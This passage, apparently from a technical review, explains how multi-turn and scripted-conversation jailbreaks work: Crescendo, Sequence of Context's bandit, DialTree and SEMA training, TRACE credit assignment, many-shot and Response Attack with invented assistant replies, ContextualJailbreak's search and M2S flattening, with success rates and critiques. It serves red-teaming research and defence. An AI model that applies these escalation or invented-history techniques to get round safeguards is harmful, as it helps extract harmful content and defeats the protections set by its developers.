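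| 4 | Asks it to finish the game by adding the answer under its clue | Writes "heron" | 100% | 3 |

The fourth message can refer to "its clue" because the chatbot wrote one. The attacker model still has the failed third question in its history, so it can try something else, but the chatbot has no record of having refused. Crescendomation hides only failed attempts from the target, while PAIR also hides partial successes.

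Removing refused turns probably matters more for some targets than for others. He and colleagues trained attackers that leave refusals in the conversation, then examined attacks in which the target refused in the first two of five turns. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did. This suggests that removal would help most on models like GPT-OSS-20B. But the researchers did not test removal, and an early refusal may simply indicate a harder request.

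The tester also needs control over the conversation's history. An API usually provides this, and ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit an earlier message. In the manual tests, the team had to start a new conversation when a chat service lacked this feature. A finished transcript understates the number of queries used, since the heron run took four but its transcript shows only three turns.

Crescendomation's default limits are ten rounds and ten removals per run, and ten runs per behaviour. The published algorithm, read literally, counts a refused question as one of the ten rounds, so the limit on removals would never take effect and a behaviour could use at most 100 queries. If the software counts refused questions separately, the maximum is 200.

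### Crescendo's original results

The main experiment used the 50 AdvBench behaviours from the PAIR tests. Russinovich's team ran each method in the table ten times per behaviour. They report the average success rate across runs and the percentage of behaviours on which at least one run succeeded. The Contextual Interaction Attack is the fixed-plan method that writes all its turns in one call. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with examples of harmful questions and answers.

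| Method | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any run | Gemini-Pro, average run | Gemini-Pro, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendomation | 56.2 | 98 | 82.6 | 100 |
| PAIR | 40.0 | 76 | 33.0 | 80 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0 | 86 | 35.4 | 88 |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6 | 82 | 42.4 | 92 |

The paper's summary gives Crescendo's lead on GPT-4 as 29% to 61%. These figures divide the gap by Crescendo's own score, so they are neither percentage points nor relative improvements in the usual sense. In the average run, Crescendo led PAIR by 16.2 percentage points, which makes it about 40% more successful.

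The results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover two models from 2023, and the team gave each method the same number of runs but not the same number of queries. The many-shot baseline may also be weaker than the original, since the team had to rebuild it from a description, with examples from another dataset. Later, more controlled comparisons are a better guide to Crescendo's ranking.

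### How Sequence of Context chooses its messages

Crescendo's attacker model generates each message during the conversation. Sequence of Context instead uses messages that a language model wrote in advance, and the program only chooses among them. Ramesh and colleagues call these messages context-switching queries and sort them into seven categories: storytelling, emotional engagement, authority imposition, statistical justification, ethical reassurance, conflicting choices and context misdirection. An attack begins with the plain request. If the target refuses, the program sends a message from one of the categories and continues in the same conversation.

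A multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after slot machines or "one-armed bandits", learns which category to use. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide plays between testing machines and using the one that has paid best so far. Here, the categories are the machines and a successful jailbreak is the payout. The program picks a category at random with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise picks the one with the highest value *Q*.

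A judge gives each reply a reward *r*, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. The program subtracts a cost to get *R*, then moves the value of the chosen category *a* towards the result:

*R* = *r* − *w₁* ln(1 + *t*) − *w₂* ln(1 + *E*/(*E* + *X*)),

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + (*R* − *Q*(*a*)) / *N*(*a*).

Here *t* is the number of the current message, *E* and *X* are the numbers of random and best-value choices so far, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the program has chosen category *a*, including this time, and *w₁* and *w₂* are weights.

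Suppose the program is attacking the heron chatbot with *w₁* = 0.05 and *w₂* = 0.1. It has sent 19 messages, four of them chosen at random. Storytelling has been used four times and has the highest value, 0.30.

- **Message 20.** The program sends a story and the chatbot reveals the word, so *r* = 1. The cost is 0.05 × ln 21 + 0.1 × ln(1 + 4/19) = 0.17, which leaves *R* = 0.83. This is the fifth use, so the new value is 0.30 + (0.83 − 0.30)/5 = 0.41.
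- **Message 21.** Storytelling still has the highest value, but this time the chatbot refuses, so *r* = 0. The cost is again about 0.17, so *R* = −0.17. The new value is 0.41 + (−0.17 − 0.41)/6 = 0.31.

One success and one failure therefore leave the value almost where it started. As the program uses a category more often, each new result changes that category's value less.

The cost grows with *t* and, at any given message, is the same whichever category the program picks. Its main effect is therefore to lower the values of categories that the program happens to try late. Ramesh's team describe the cost as a way to discourage excessive exploration, but *ε* alone determines how often the program explores.

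Despite its name, Sequence of Context also can't learn that one category works best after another, because its bandit stores a single value for each category, regardless of what came before it or where it falls in the sequence. In the published test procedure, the program doesn't update these values, so apart from random choices it would keep picking the same category. However, the team reports that the mix of categories changed during attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ethical reassurance was more common early on, while conflicting choices and context misdirection were more common later.

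### What the 95% success rate covers

Ramesh and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, compared with 35% for PAIR and 32% for GCG. They tested the method mainly on four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. In smaller additional tests, it succeeded on about 90% of requests to Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B, and on 91% of requests to Command-R, a commercial model from Cohere. They claim to surpass PAIR by 63.15%, using the same unusual calculation as the Crescendo paper, but the difference is 60 percentage points.

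Llama-3.1-8B was both one of the targets and the judge that produced the rewards and the success rate. The team found that 97.8% of the judge's verdicts were correct on a set of toxic and non-toxic statements, but those statements were not replies to jailbreaks. The judge was also asked only whether a text is unsafe, without seeing the original request, so a reply can count as a success if it contains something objectionable that does not answer the request.

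A further test measured whether the learned values carry over to new categories of request. The success rate averaged 92.1% across five splits of the data into training and test categories. But in one split, as printed, three of the six test categories also appear in the training set.

Choosing messages by the bandit's learned values led to more unsafe replies than choosing at random, and the gap widened as the conversations grew longer. The method's success therefore depends partly on learning. Random choice among the same messages is a fairer baseline for the bandit than PAIR, which has to write its own messages.

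### Why the bandit's guarantees do not carry over

Ramesh's team also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let *Δ* be the smallest gap between the average reward of the best category and that of any other. For *K* categories and a run of *T* messages, they bound the expected number of selections before the program settles on the best category by

2*K* ln *T* / *Δ*².

Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to fall from the true average. As they apply it, the rewards from a category must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Slot machine payouts fit this assumption because they don't depend on earlier plays, but in a conversation the same message can fail at the start and work later.

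Suppose the heron chatbot reveals the word in response to a story only if it has already given a clue. The average reward for storytelling then depends on how often the program has already sent messages that produce clues. Storytelling therefore has no fixed success rate for the program to estimate, and the best category changes during the conversation. Ramesh's team acknowledge in their main text that rewards depend on earlier messages, which they say makes the bound harder to derive, but the proof in their appendix treats the rewards as independent.

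The paper's introduction describes *ε*, the rate of random choices, as decreasing over time, but the published algorithm keeps it constant. With *ε* = 0.1 and seven categories, the program keeps picking each category at random about once every 70 messages. The number of poor choices therefore grows in proportion to *T*, so no bound based on ln *T* can hold for long runs.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to be useful. With seven categories, a gap of 0.2 and 100 messages, it allows about 1,600 selections, 16 times as many as the run contains. The paper's abstract also presents it as a bound on the time until a jailbreak, but it applies to the time until the program identifies the best category. The method may well work in practice, but the theory doesn't explain why. To account for earlier turns, a method would need to learn the value of a message given the conversation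 so far, as trained attackers try to do.

### Skeleton-of-Thought, Skeleton Key and outline attacks

The abbreviation SoC, for Sequence of Context, is easy to confuse with SoT, for Skeleton-of-Thought. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced SoT to generate long answers faster, not as an attack. The model first writes a short outline of its answer. A program then sends the model separate requests to expand each point, all at the same time, and joins the results. This more than doubled the speed of 8 of the 12 models tested. SoT is unsuitable for problems such as mathematics, where later steps need the details of earlier ones, because no request includes the text written for the other points.

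In Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024, the user tries to persuade the model to revise its rules so that it adds a warning to forbidden content instead of refusing to produce it.

Other attacks do use outlines, including the Outline Filling Attack in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2025). A helper model breaks a request into an outline of very short headings, and the target receives the whole outline in one message with an instruction to fill it in. Zhang and colleagues think this works because splitting the request keeps the target from recognising the whole as harmful.

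They wrote 75 outlines for each of 80 questions and sent each outline 20 times. On questions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, the average outline succeeded 63% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 41% on Qwen. A reply counted as harmful if at least one of three judgements was "harmful". This criterion is generous, but it applied to every outline, and outlines for the same question still often had very different success rates.

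These differences were partly predictable. The team trained a small model on some of the results, then showed it pairs of outlines for new questions. It picked the more successful outline 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the target, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the model cut the expected number of queries before the first success on GPT-4o-mini from 11.0 to 1.8 on JailbreakBench. The lower figure excludes the 90,000 queries needed to collect the training data for each target.

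The Outline Filling Attack uses a single message, but the same structure could work over several turns. A program could ask the target for an outline, then ask it to expand one point at a time, so that the target elaborates on its own text, as in Crescendo. In the single-message form, the helper model writes the outline, and the target may respond differently to headings it did not write.

### DialTree: training on a tree of conversations

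In PAIR and Crescendomation, the attacker model's weights never change. Other attackers are trained against a target beforehand to write better attacks. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, by Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), introduces DialTree, an attacker trained this way with reinforcement learning.

Its attacker model is Llama-3.1-8B. The team first fine-tuned it on 397 example conversations, then trained it further on 500 goals against the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. For each goal, the attacker model writes four opening messages, and the target answers each one. The program then branches each active conversation into four at every turn, up to five turns. It discards malformed messages and off-topic conversations, and keeps a random selection of the rest to limit the size of the tree. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a classifier gives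 any of its replies a harm score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The tree resembles TAP's, but its branches share the start of a conversation, including the target's replies, so the attacker model can learn which continuation was better. After training, the attacker model holds one conversation per attempt, without a tree.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each conversation with others on the same goal. If conversation *i* has reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

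*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the attacker model tries four conversations with the heron chatbot, and the chatbot reveals the word in only one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful conversation has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything the attacker model wrote in the successful conversation more likely and everything it wrote in the others less likely.

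Early in training, most conversations failed, and the updates had the side effect of penalising the markers that the attacker model uses to separate its reasoning from its message. The share of malformed outputs rose from near zero to over 70%. Guo's team solved this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever a conversation had a negative advantage.

DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of 200 HarmBench behaviours across 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Its success rate was 90% on GPT-4.1-mini, 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% on GPT-OSS-20B. The next best method, X-Teaming, averaged 37.3%. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harm ratings. The classifier used in training was a different model, so the attacker could not raise its test score just by exploiting that classifier's mistakes. DialTree needed at most five queries per attempt, compared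 with about 40 for PAIR and TAP, although this count excludes the queries made during training.

In a smaller version of the DialTree experiment, removing all pruning lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points, while removing the tree lowered it by about 10. In TAP, by contrast, branching accounted for most of the gain in success. Pruning may matter more in DialTree because a bad branch wastes queries and also becomes training data.

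Guo and colleagues found that the trained attacker used strategies absent from the 397 examples, including switching between languages within a message and gradual escalation. Crescendo's designers had to write gradual escalation into their attacker model's instructions, but the trained attacker learned it by practicing against one small model. The trained attacker also worked on much larger models from other companies.

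### SEMA: many turns without adaptation

Crescendo and DialTree both hold long conversations and adapt to the replies, so their success doesn't show which of these features matters. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses multiple turns but doesn't adapt to the replies. Its attacker model writes all its messages before the conversation starts, and the program sends them in order.

A fixed plan can still refer back to replies that the program never reads. For example, the three-question plan for the heron chatbot included a question about the tallest of the birds.

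The danger is that the conversation drifts, so that the last reply is willing and detailed but no longer about the original request. Feng and colleagues designed a reward to prevent this. After each practice conversation, GPT-4.1-mini scores the final reply from 0 to 1 on three qualities, and the reward is

*R* = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

where alignment measures how well the reply matches the original request. Suppose the heron chatbot ends with a long account of marsh ecology. If it scores 0.1 for alignment, 0 for risk and 0.9 for detail, the reward is only 0.045. A reply that reveals the word and scores 1, 1 and 0.8 earns 0.9. Because alignment multiplies the other scores, no amount of detail can make up for a change of subject.

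When Feng's team left alignment out of the reward, the success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, although the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker model only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, which the targets always answered without revealing anything harmful.

The fairest comparison between SEMA and the adaptive methods is on GPT-4.1-mini, because Crescendo and most of the other adaptive methods in the experiment interacted only with that model. The team replayed their messages on the other targets. On GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded on 83.3% of AdvBench behaviours, compared with 48.5% for Crescendo, but SEMA had trained on four-fifths of AdvBench. On HarmBench, which it had not trained on, the rates were 79.8% and 47.8%.

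This table groups the HarmBench results for GPT-4.1-mini by whether the attacker model was trained and whether it adapts. Jigsaw Puzzle is a hand-designed method that splits a request into pieces and sends them over several turns.

| | Fixed plan | Adapts to replies |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Jigsaw Puzzle, 62.3% | Crescendo, 47.8% |
| Training | SEMA, 79.8% | DialTree, 90.0% (separate test, different judge) |

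A multi-turn attack can work without adapting to the target's replies. But the table does not show how much adaptation adds, because SEMA and Crescendo also differ in training. SEMA's attacker model had already learned from many practice conversations which plans tend to work, while Crescendo's had only its instructions and examples. A clean test of adaptation would train the same attacker model twice, once with access to the replies and once without. Jigsaw Puzzle's lead over Crescendo is also particular to GPT-4.1-mini. On Qwen2.5-3B, Jigsaw Puzzle succeeded on 17.6% of behaviours and Crescendo on 40.9%, even though Crescendo's messages were written for another model.

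SEMA's advantage nearly vanished on GPT-OSS-20B, a harder target. SEMA and Crescendo both succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench behaviours according to one judge, and on 39.0% and 35.2% respectively according to the HarmBench classifier. He's team later measured only 10.7% for Crescendo on the same model with the same classifier. Differences in how researchers run a baseline can evidently affect results more than differences between methods.

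Feng's team trained versions of SEMA with a maximum of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 turns. Success rose up to seven turns and fell at ten. The total length of the messages followed the same pattern, so the benefit may come partly from more text. The team suspects that ten turns did worse because a small attacker model can't reliably write ten-message plans. In DialTree, success rose up to five turns and dipped at seven. Guo's team suspects that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance about a long conversation.

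### Giving credit to individual turns

GRPO gives every turn in a successful conversation the same credit. In the heron run, the opening question about guessing games would get as much credit as the request for a clue, even if only the request mattered. To divide the credit more accurately, He and colleagues designed a method called TRACE.

They first measured how often individual turns matter. For each successful conversation, they removed one earlier message and its reply, kept the final message, and had the target write its last reply again. The attack still succeeded in 52.9% of cases, and they classed the removed turns in those cases as redundant. In failed conversations, removing a turn made the attack succeed 5.9% of the time.

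These percentages are rough. A target can reply differently to the same conversation, so some turns may have seemed essential only because the new reply happened to be a refusal. Removing one clue at a time can also make two clues look redundant if either would have been enough.

TRACE turns these tests into weights. Let *cₜ* be the drop in the final reply's harm score when the program removes turn *t*. It standardises the drops within the conversation to get *zₜ*, and gives each turn before the last the weight

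*mₜ* = (1 − *λ*) + *λ*(*n* − 1) exp(*zₜ*) / Σₛ exp(*zₛ*),

where *n* is the number of turns, the sum covers all turns before the last, and *λ* controls how unequal the weights can be. The last turn has a weight of 1.

Suppose a successful four-turn conversation with the heron chatbot has an advantage of 1.73, and *λ* is 0.5. Removing the first or third turn doesn't change the harm score, while removing the second, which produced a clue, lowers it by 0.9. After standardisation, these reductions become −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, which give weights of 0.65, 1.71 and 0.65. Multiplying the weights by the advantage gives the second turn a credit of 2.96 and the first and third 1.12 each. The weights average 1, so the method redistributes the credit without increasing the total.

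TRACE needs a different rule for failed conversations, because removing a turn rarely makes them succeed. He et al. found that successful attacks usually begin with safe messages and become more harmful later, while failed ones often ask for too much too early or stay harmless until the end. TRACE therefore assigns more of the blame to messages that are unusually harmful or unusually mild for their place in the conversation, and to those that stray from the request. It also subtracts a fixed penalty for each message that the target refuses. Crescendomation's attacker model keeps track of refusals within a run, whereas this penalty is used to train the attacker's weights, so its effect carries over to later conversations.

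The team trained Qwen2.5-3B as the attacker model and added these parts one at a time. The average success rates cover three targets and three test sets:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% |
| GRPO with equal credit | 72.4% |
| With credit by turn in successful conversations | 77.5% |
| With credit by turn in failed conversations as well | 81.6% |
| With the penalty for refusals as well | 85.0% |

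Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and more precise credit assignment added 12.6 percentage points. In the same experiment, Crescendo, which used the much larger GPT-4o to write its messages, averaged 28.7%, about the same as the untrained attacker model.

An attacker model trained against one target can become too specialised. One trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 56% of HarmBench behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, while one trained against the Llama model itself reached 80%. Training against both raised the rate on the Llama model to 84% and the overall average to 87.1%. With five attempts per behaviour, this version also succeeded on 96.7% of behaviours on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which it had trained against.

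A developer can use the same credits to find where in a conversation the target should have become more careful. He's team used them to find the intermediate turns that made successful attacks possible, wrote safer replies for those turns, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. TRACE's success rate on that model fell from 87.8% to 9.4%. The training also worked against ActorAttack, a different multi-turn method, whose success rate fell from 47.2% to 15.7%. The model's score on a test of school mathematics dropped only from 86.5% to 84.5%. Training only on the final, openly harmful turns gave a slightly weaker defence against both attacks.

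## Sending a conversation written in advance: does the format itself matter?

Researchers report success rates above 90% for some scripted conversations, in which the tester invents the target's earlier replies. One team attributes this success to the dialogue format itself. But the same words in one ordinary message might work nearly as well, and published tests of this have produced conflicting results.

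### How a tester sends an invented history

Programs often reach a language model through an interface that keeps no record of the conversation. *Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes one in which every request must, by default, contain the whole conversation so far, as a list of messages with role labels such as "user" and "assistant". Developers can script a conversation because they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Software then joins the messages into one text, with special markers around each role's words, and the model continues that text.

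Suppose a tester has three questions for the heron chatbot. The second asks for a clue to its secret word, and the third asks it to add the answer. The tester can deliver them in three ways:

- In a live conversation, the chatbot writes the first two replies, and the program sends them back with each new question.
- In a scripted conversation, the tester writes those two replies, including the clue, and labels them as the assistant's.
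- In flattened form, the tester pastes the same exchange into one message, so every word carries the user's label.

The last request of the live conversation has the same structure as the scripted one, but the chatbot itself wrote the replies in the live conversation. The scripted and flattened versions have the same words and differ only in their labels.

Claude models newer than version 4.5 reject prefills, a related technique in which the message list ends with an assistant message for the model to continue. They still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the list.

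A target can sometimes tell that it didn't write a reply attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected harmless either-or questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They inserted an earlier reply in which the model chose the other option, then asked for a final answer. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer but, when asked, said it had written the inserted reply. In 4%, it recognised that it hadn't written the reply but kept the inserted answer.

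These were preferences rather than refusals, but a scripted attack could still fail on a target that would have complied if it had written the same replies itself. A scripted attack can also succeed where a live one would fail, because the script can include replies that the target would never have written.

### Hundreds of invented replies, or just one

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) uses the invented history as a set of examples. In it, an assistant answers up to hundreds of harmful questions, and the real question comes at the end. A version for the heron chatbot might contain 200 exchanges in which an assistant reveals other secret words. On Claude 2.0, the attack didn't work at all with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

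The effect of adding examples follows a power law. If *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the probability of a particular harmful answer, then on average

−log *p* = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*,

where *C* sets how difficult the attack is with few examples, *α* sets how quickly more examples help, and *K* is a limit that no number of examples can overcome. Suppose *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. Four examples then give a probability of 2%, 64 give 37% and 256 give 61%. If a change of format doubled *C*, the tester would need four times as many examples to get the same probability.

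Anil and colleagues tested such changes by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The new labels changed *C* but hardly affected *α*, and they seemed to make the attack more effective. The attack therefore didn't need the standard labels, at least with many examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve on Llama-3.1-8B.

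*Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs only one invented exchange. A helper model rewords the request, writes a mildly harmful reply and adds a follow-up question. Depending on the version, the reply is either a full answer, followed by a request for an alternative, or only an outline, followed by a request for the details. The program doesn't adjust after failures, so this is a fixed procedure rather than a search.

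With up to three dialogues per behaviour, the full-answer version succeeded on an average of 94.8% of HarmBench behaviours across eight models from 2024 and 2025, and the outline version on 89.1%. The outline result is arguably more worrying, because a tester using the full-answer version already has a harmful answer. Many-shot jailbreaking averaged only 6.7% in the same experiment and failed completely on GPT-4.1.

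The content of the invented reply matters a great deal. With one dialogue per behaviour, the full-answer version succeeded 78.7% of the time. Sending the reworded request without the reply or follow-up succeeded 48.5% of the time. Replacing the reply with a sentence that merely agreed to help lowered the rate to 40.5%, so an invented agreement to help is not enough on its own.

### How ContextualJailbreak searches for dialogues

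Response Attack builds every dialogue in the same way. ContextualJailbreak, by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, instead searches for dialogues that work. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes new candidates from earlier ones and favours those that scored well. It handles one behaviour at a time:

1. The program picks up to two earlier dialogues for this behaviour, with their scores and the judge's reasons.
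2. It chooses one of five mutation operators at random. These are general ways to frame a conversation, such as giving the assistant a role or setting the discussion in a story.
3. The attacker model, Qwen3-8B, writes a new dialogue that ends with a user message.
4. The program checks that the dialogue has the right structure and sends it to the target in one query.
5. A small judge gives clear refusals a score of 0. A larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scores all other replies from 0 to 5 and explains why they fall short of 5.
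6. The program stores the dialogue. It stops after a score of 5 or after 100 attempts.

To pick earlier dialogues, the program groups them by score. With *K* groups, it chooses group *i* with probability

*pᵢ* = 0.9 exp(*sᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*τ*) + 0.1/*K*,

where *sᵢ* is the group's score on a normalised scale and *τ* is a temperature that starts at 0.1 and falls during the run. Suppose the attacks on the heron chatbot have produced scores of 0, 2 and 4, which become 0, 0.4 and 0.8. At the starting temperature, the program picks those groups with probabilities of 3%, 5% and 92%. It therefore builds mostly on near-misses but occasionally returns to failures, which GPTFuzzer would have discarded.

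Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested the method on 50 HarmBench behaviours and four open models. Each cell in this table shows the percentage of behaviours that scored at least 4, followed by the percentage that scored 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

| Target | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 / 28 | 74 / 46 | 90 / 72 |
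| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 / 48 | 96 / 78 | 100 / 90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96 / 36 | 100 / 68 | 100 / 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 62 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 94 |

The number of attempts matters most on GPT-OSS-120B, the hardest target. Crescendo, the strongest baseline there, reached a score of 4 on 56% of behaviours. ContextualJailbreak was below 56% after 10 attempts and above it after 50. Its lead was clearer at a score of 5, which Crescendo reached on only 8% to 24% of behaviours, depending on the target. GPT-OSS-120B scored its own replies in these tests, and the team left human checks of its scoring to future work.

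### Transfer to closed models

The team took 40 dialogues that had scored 5 on GPT-OSS-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models:

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Full refusals, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 |

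These rates count dialogues rather than behaviours. The main search had reached a score of 5 on only 36 behaviours, so some behaviours probably appear more than once. Each model received each dialogue only once, so the search had no chance to adapt. The low rates on the Claude models show that these attacks transferred poorly, but a search run directly against Claude might still succeed.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's safety training. Another possible explanation is that the Claude models are better at noticing or resisting invented replies, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did in the test by Wang and colleagues. Sending the same 40 attacks in flattened form would help separate these explanations. If the flattened versions worked better on Claude, the invented assistant messages would probably be part of why Claude refused the original versions.

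Transfer between the open models depended heavily on direction. Dialogues found on GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 4 on GPT-OSS-20B 72% of the time, on Qwen3-8B 70% and on Llama-3.1-70B 46%. In the other direction, the rates on GPT-OSS-120B were only 24% for dialogues found on GPT-OSS-20B, 2% for those found on Qwen3-8B and 6% for those found on Llama-3.1-70B. Testers who want attacks that transfer to other models would therefore probably do better to search on a model that is hard to attack.

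### What the format test measured

To find out how much the dialogue format contributes, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared the dialogues with flattened versions and with the last message alone. Each cell again shows the percentage that reached at least 4 and the percentage that reached 5.

| Target | Last message alone | Flattened text | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 / 12 | 72 / 38 | 90 / 74 |
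| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 / 4 | 62 / 20 | 100 / 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 / 14 | 66 / 36 | 100 / 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 / 6 | 94 / 22 | 100 / 98 |
| Mean | 37.5 / 9 | 73.5 / 29 | 97.5 / 90 |

They conclude that the conversational structure itself makes the attack effective. In their explanation, the target treats the invented replies as commitments it has already made, which a refusal would break.

In the first column, the last message alone succeeded on 48% of behaviours on GPT-OSS-120B, while the direct-request baseline in the main experiment succeeded on none. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two tests probably worded the requests differently. The attacker model rewords the final request in each dialogue to make a harmful answer more likely, whereas the baseline uses the benchmark's own wording. If that explains the difference, rewording raised the success rate on this model from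 0% to 48% without any invented history.

Sending the flattened text instead of just the last message adds another 36 percentage points on average, again without any assistant labels. This gain probably comes from the added text's content rather than its length. Li and colleagues compared live conversations of similar length and found that those that escalated towards the harmful request did better on all four models, while those that didn't escalate did about as well as asking directly.

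The remaining gap, between flattened text and dialogue, is the one that matters for the claim about format, but the comparison is unfair to flattened text. The search kept dialogues because they worked as dialogues, and nobody ran an equally long search for flattened messages. The paper also doesn't report how many attempts the flattened versions had.

An extreme example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose the two formats are equally good: each dialogue has a 5% chance of working as a dialogue and, independently, a 5% chance of working when flattened. A search that tries 100 dialogues will almost always find one that works as a dialogue (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%), but that dialogue will have only a 5% chance of working when flattened. In the actual experiment, success in one format is clearly related to success in the other, or far fewer flattened attacks would have worked. Selection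 should still account for part of the gap, though the experiment can't show how much.

Selection should affect the largest gap, 90% against 29% at a score of 5, more than the others, because the search stops at 5. The transfer results also suggest an effect of selection. All 40 dialogues had scored 5 on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4o-mini, 90% of them still scored at least 4, but only 27.5% scored 5, although the format hadn't changed. A dialogue may therefore lose its top score under almost any change to the conditions in which the search found it.

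Response Attack provides a fairer comparison because it involves no search. Miao and colleagues made one dialogue per behaviour, then sent it as a dialogue, as one message with written role names, and as one message without them. The average success rates were 78.7%, 74.6% and 74.8% respectively. Putting the dialogue into one message lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points on GPT-4o and about 12 on Llama-3-8B, made almost no difference on GPT-4.1, and raised it slightly on QwQ-32B.

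These results suggest that the format has an effect, but a much smaller one than the ContextualJailbreak test implies. However, Response Attack's dialogues each contain only one invented reply. The dialogue format might help more with a longer history, since the target would see several consistent replies presented as its own.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible reason for the small effect. The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text, and found that writing style influenced the result more than the official role markers did. Invented replies that sound like an assistant may therefore keep much of their effect inside a user's message.

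In other tasks, though, labels matter a lot. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, repeated a mistaken calculation to a model under different labels and recorded how often the model explicitly rejected it. On Llama-3.3-70B, repeating the mistake as a tool's output raised that rate by 3 percentage points, while repeating it in a block of system memory raised it by 87 points. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, none of which involved a refusal. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that labels don't matter for a given model.

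### Flattening conversations written by people

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested flattening on successful jailbreak conversations from human testers. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), removes the target's replies, lists the user's messages in one prompt and asks the target to answer them in order. The list can be bulleted, numbered or written as a short computer program.

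They used 537 conversations and a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the percentage that scored at least 0.25, the threshold for success, followed by the percentage that scored 1.

| Target | Original conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 / 39.3 | 81.4 / 36.7 | 68.2 / 33.0 | 85.8 / 44.7 | 89.0 / 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 / 31.7 | 83.2 / 15.6 | 87.3 / 19.7 | 88.6 / 22.9 | 95.5 / 36.3 |
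| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 / 16.0 | 63.1 / 11.2 | 62.6 / 10.1 | 59.2 / 11.0 | 70.6 / 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 / 13.6 | 88.8 / 12.7 | 87.5 / 13.8 | 86.8 / 12.1 | 95.9 / 24.4 |

The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column, where each flattened attack gets three attempts and the original gets only one. The individual formats beat the original in 6 of 12 comparisons at the ordinary threshold, but in only 2 of 12 for perfect scores. Flattening therefore often preserved an attack's success, but it usually made the most harmful replies less common.

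The judging also favours the flattened versions. The judge read only the last reply in an original conversation, but a flattened conversation got a single reply that answered every message, so harmful material from any part could raise the score.

However, the original conversations were also at a disadvantage, because the human testers had written their messages in response to another model's replies, and a later message may not fit what a new target has just written. Ha and colleagues found that one tactic, telling the model to continue after it has refused, seemed to depend on having several turns, since a single message has no earlier refusal to follow.

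M2S and the ContextualJailbreak test also differ in what they flatten. A flattened ContextualJailbreak dialogue contains invented replies, which the target receives as part of the user's message, whereas an M2S prompt contains no replies, so the target has to write them itself. For example, if a tester lists the three questions for the heron chatbot in one message, the chatbot writes a clue before it reaches the request to add the answer. It can then build on its own clue, as it would in a live conversation, but within a single reply. This may be why M2S preserves so much of the original attacks' success.

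| | ContextualJailbreak | Response Attack | M2S |
|---|---|---|---|
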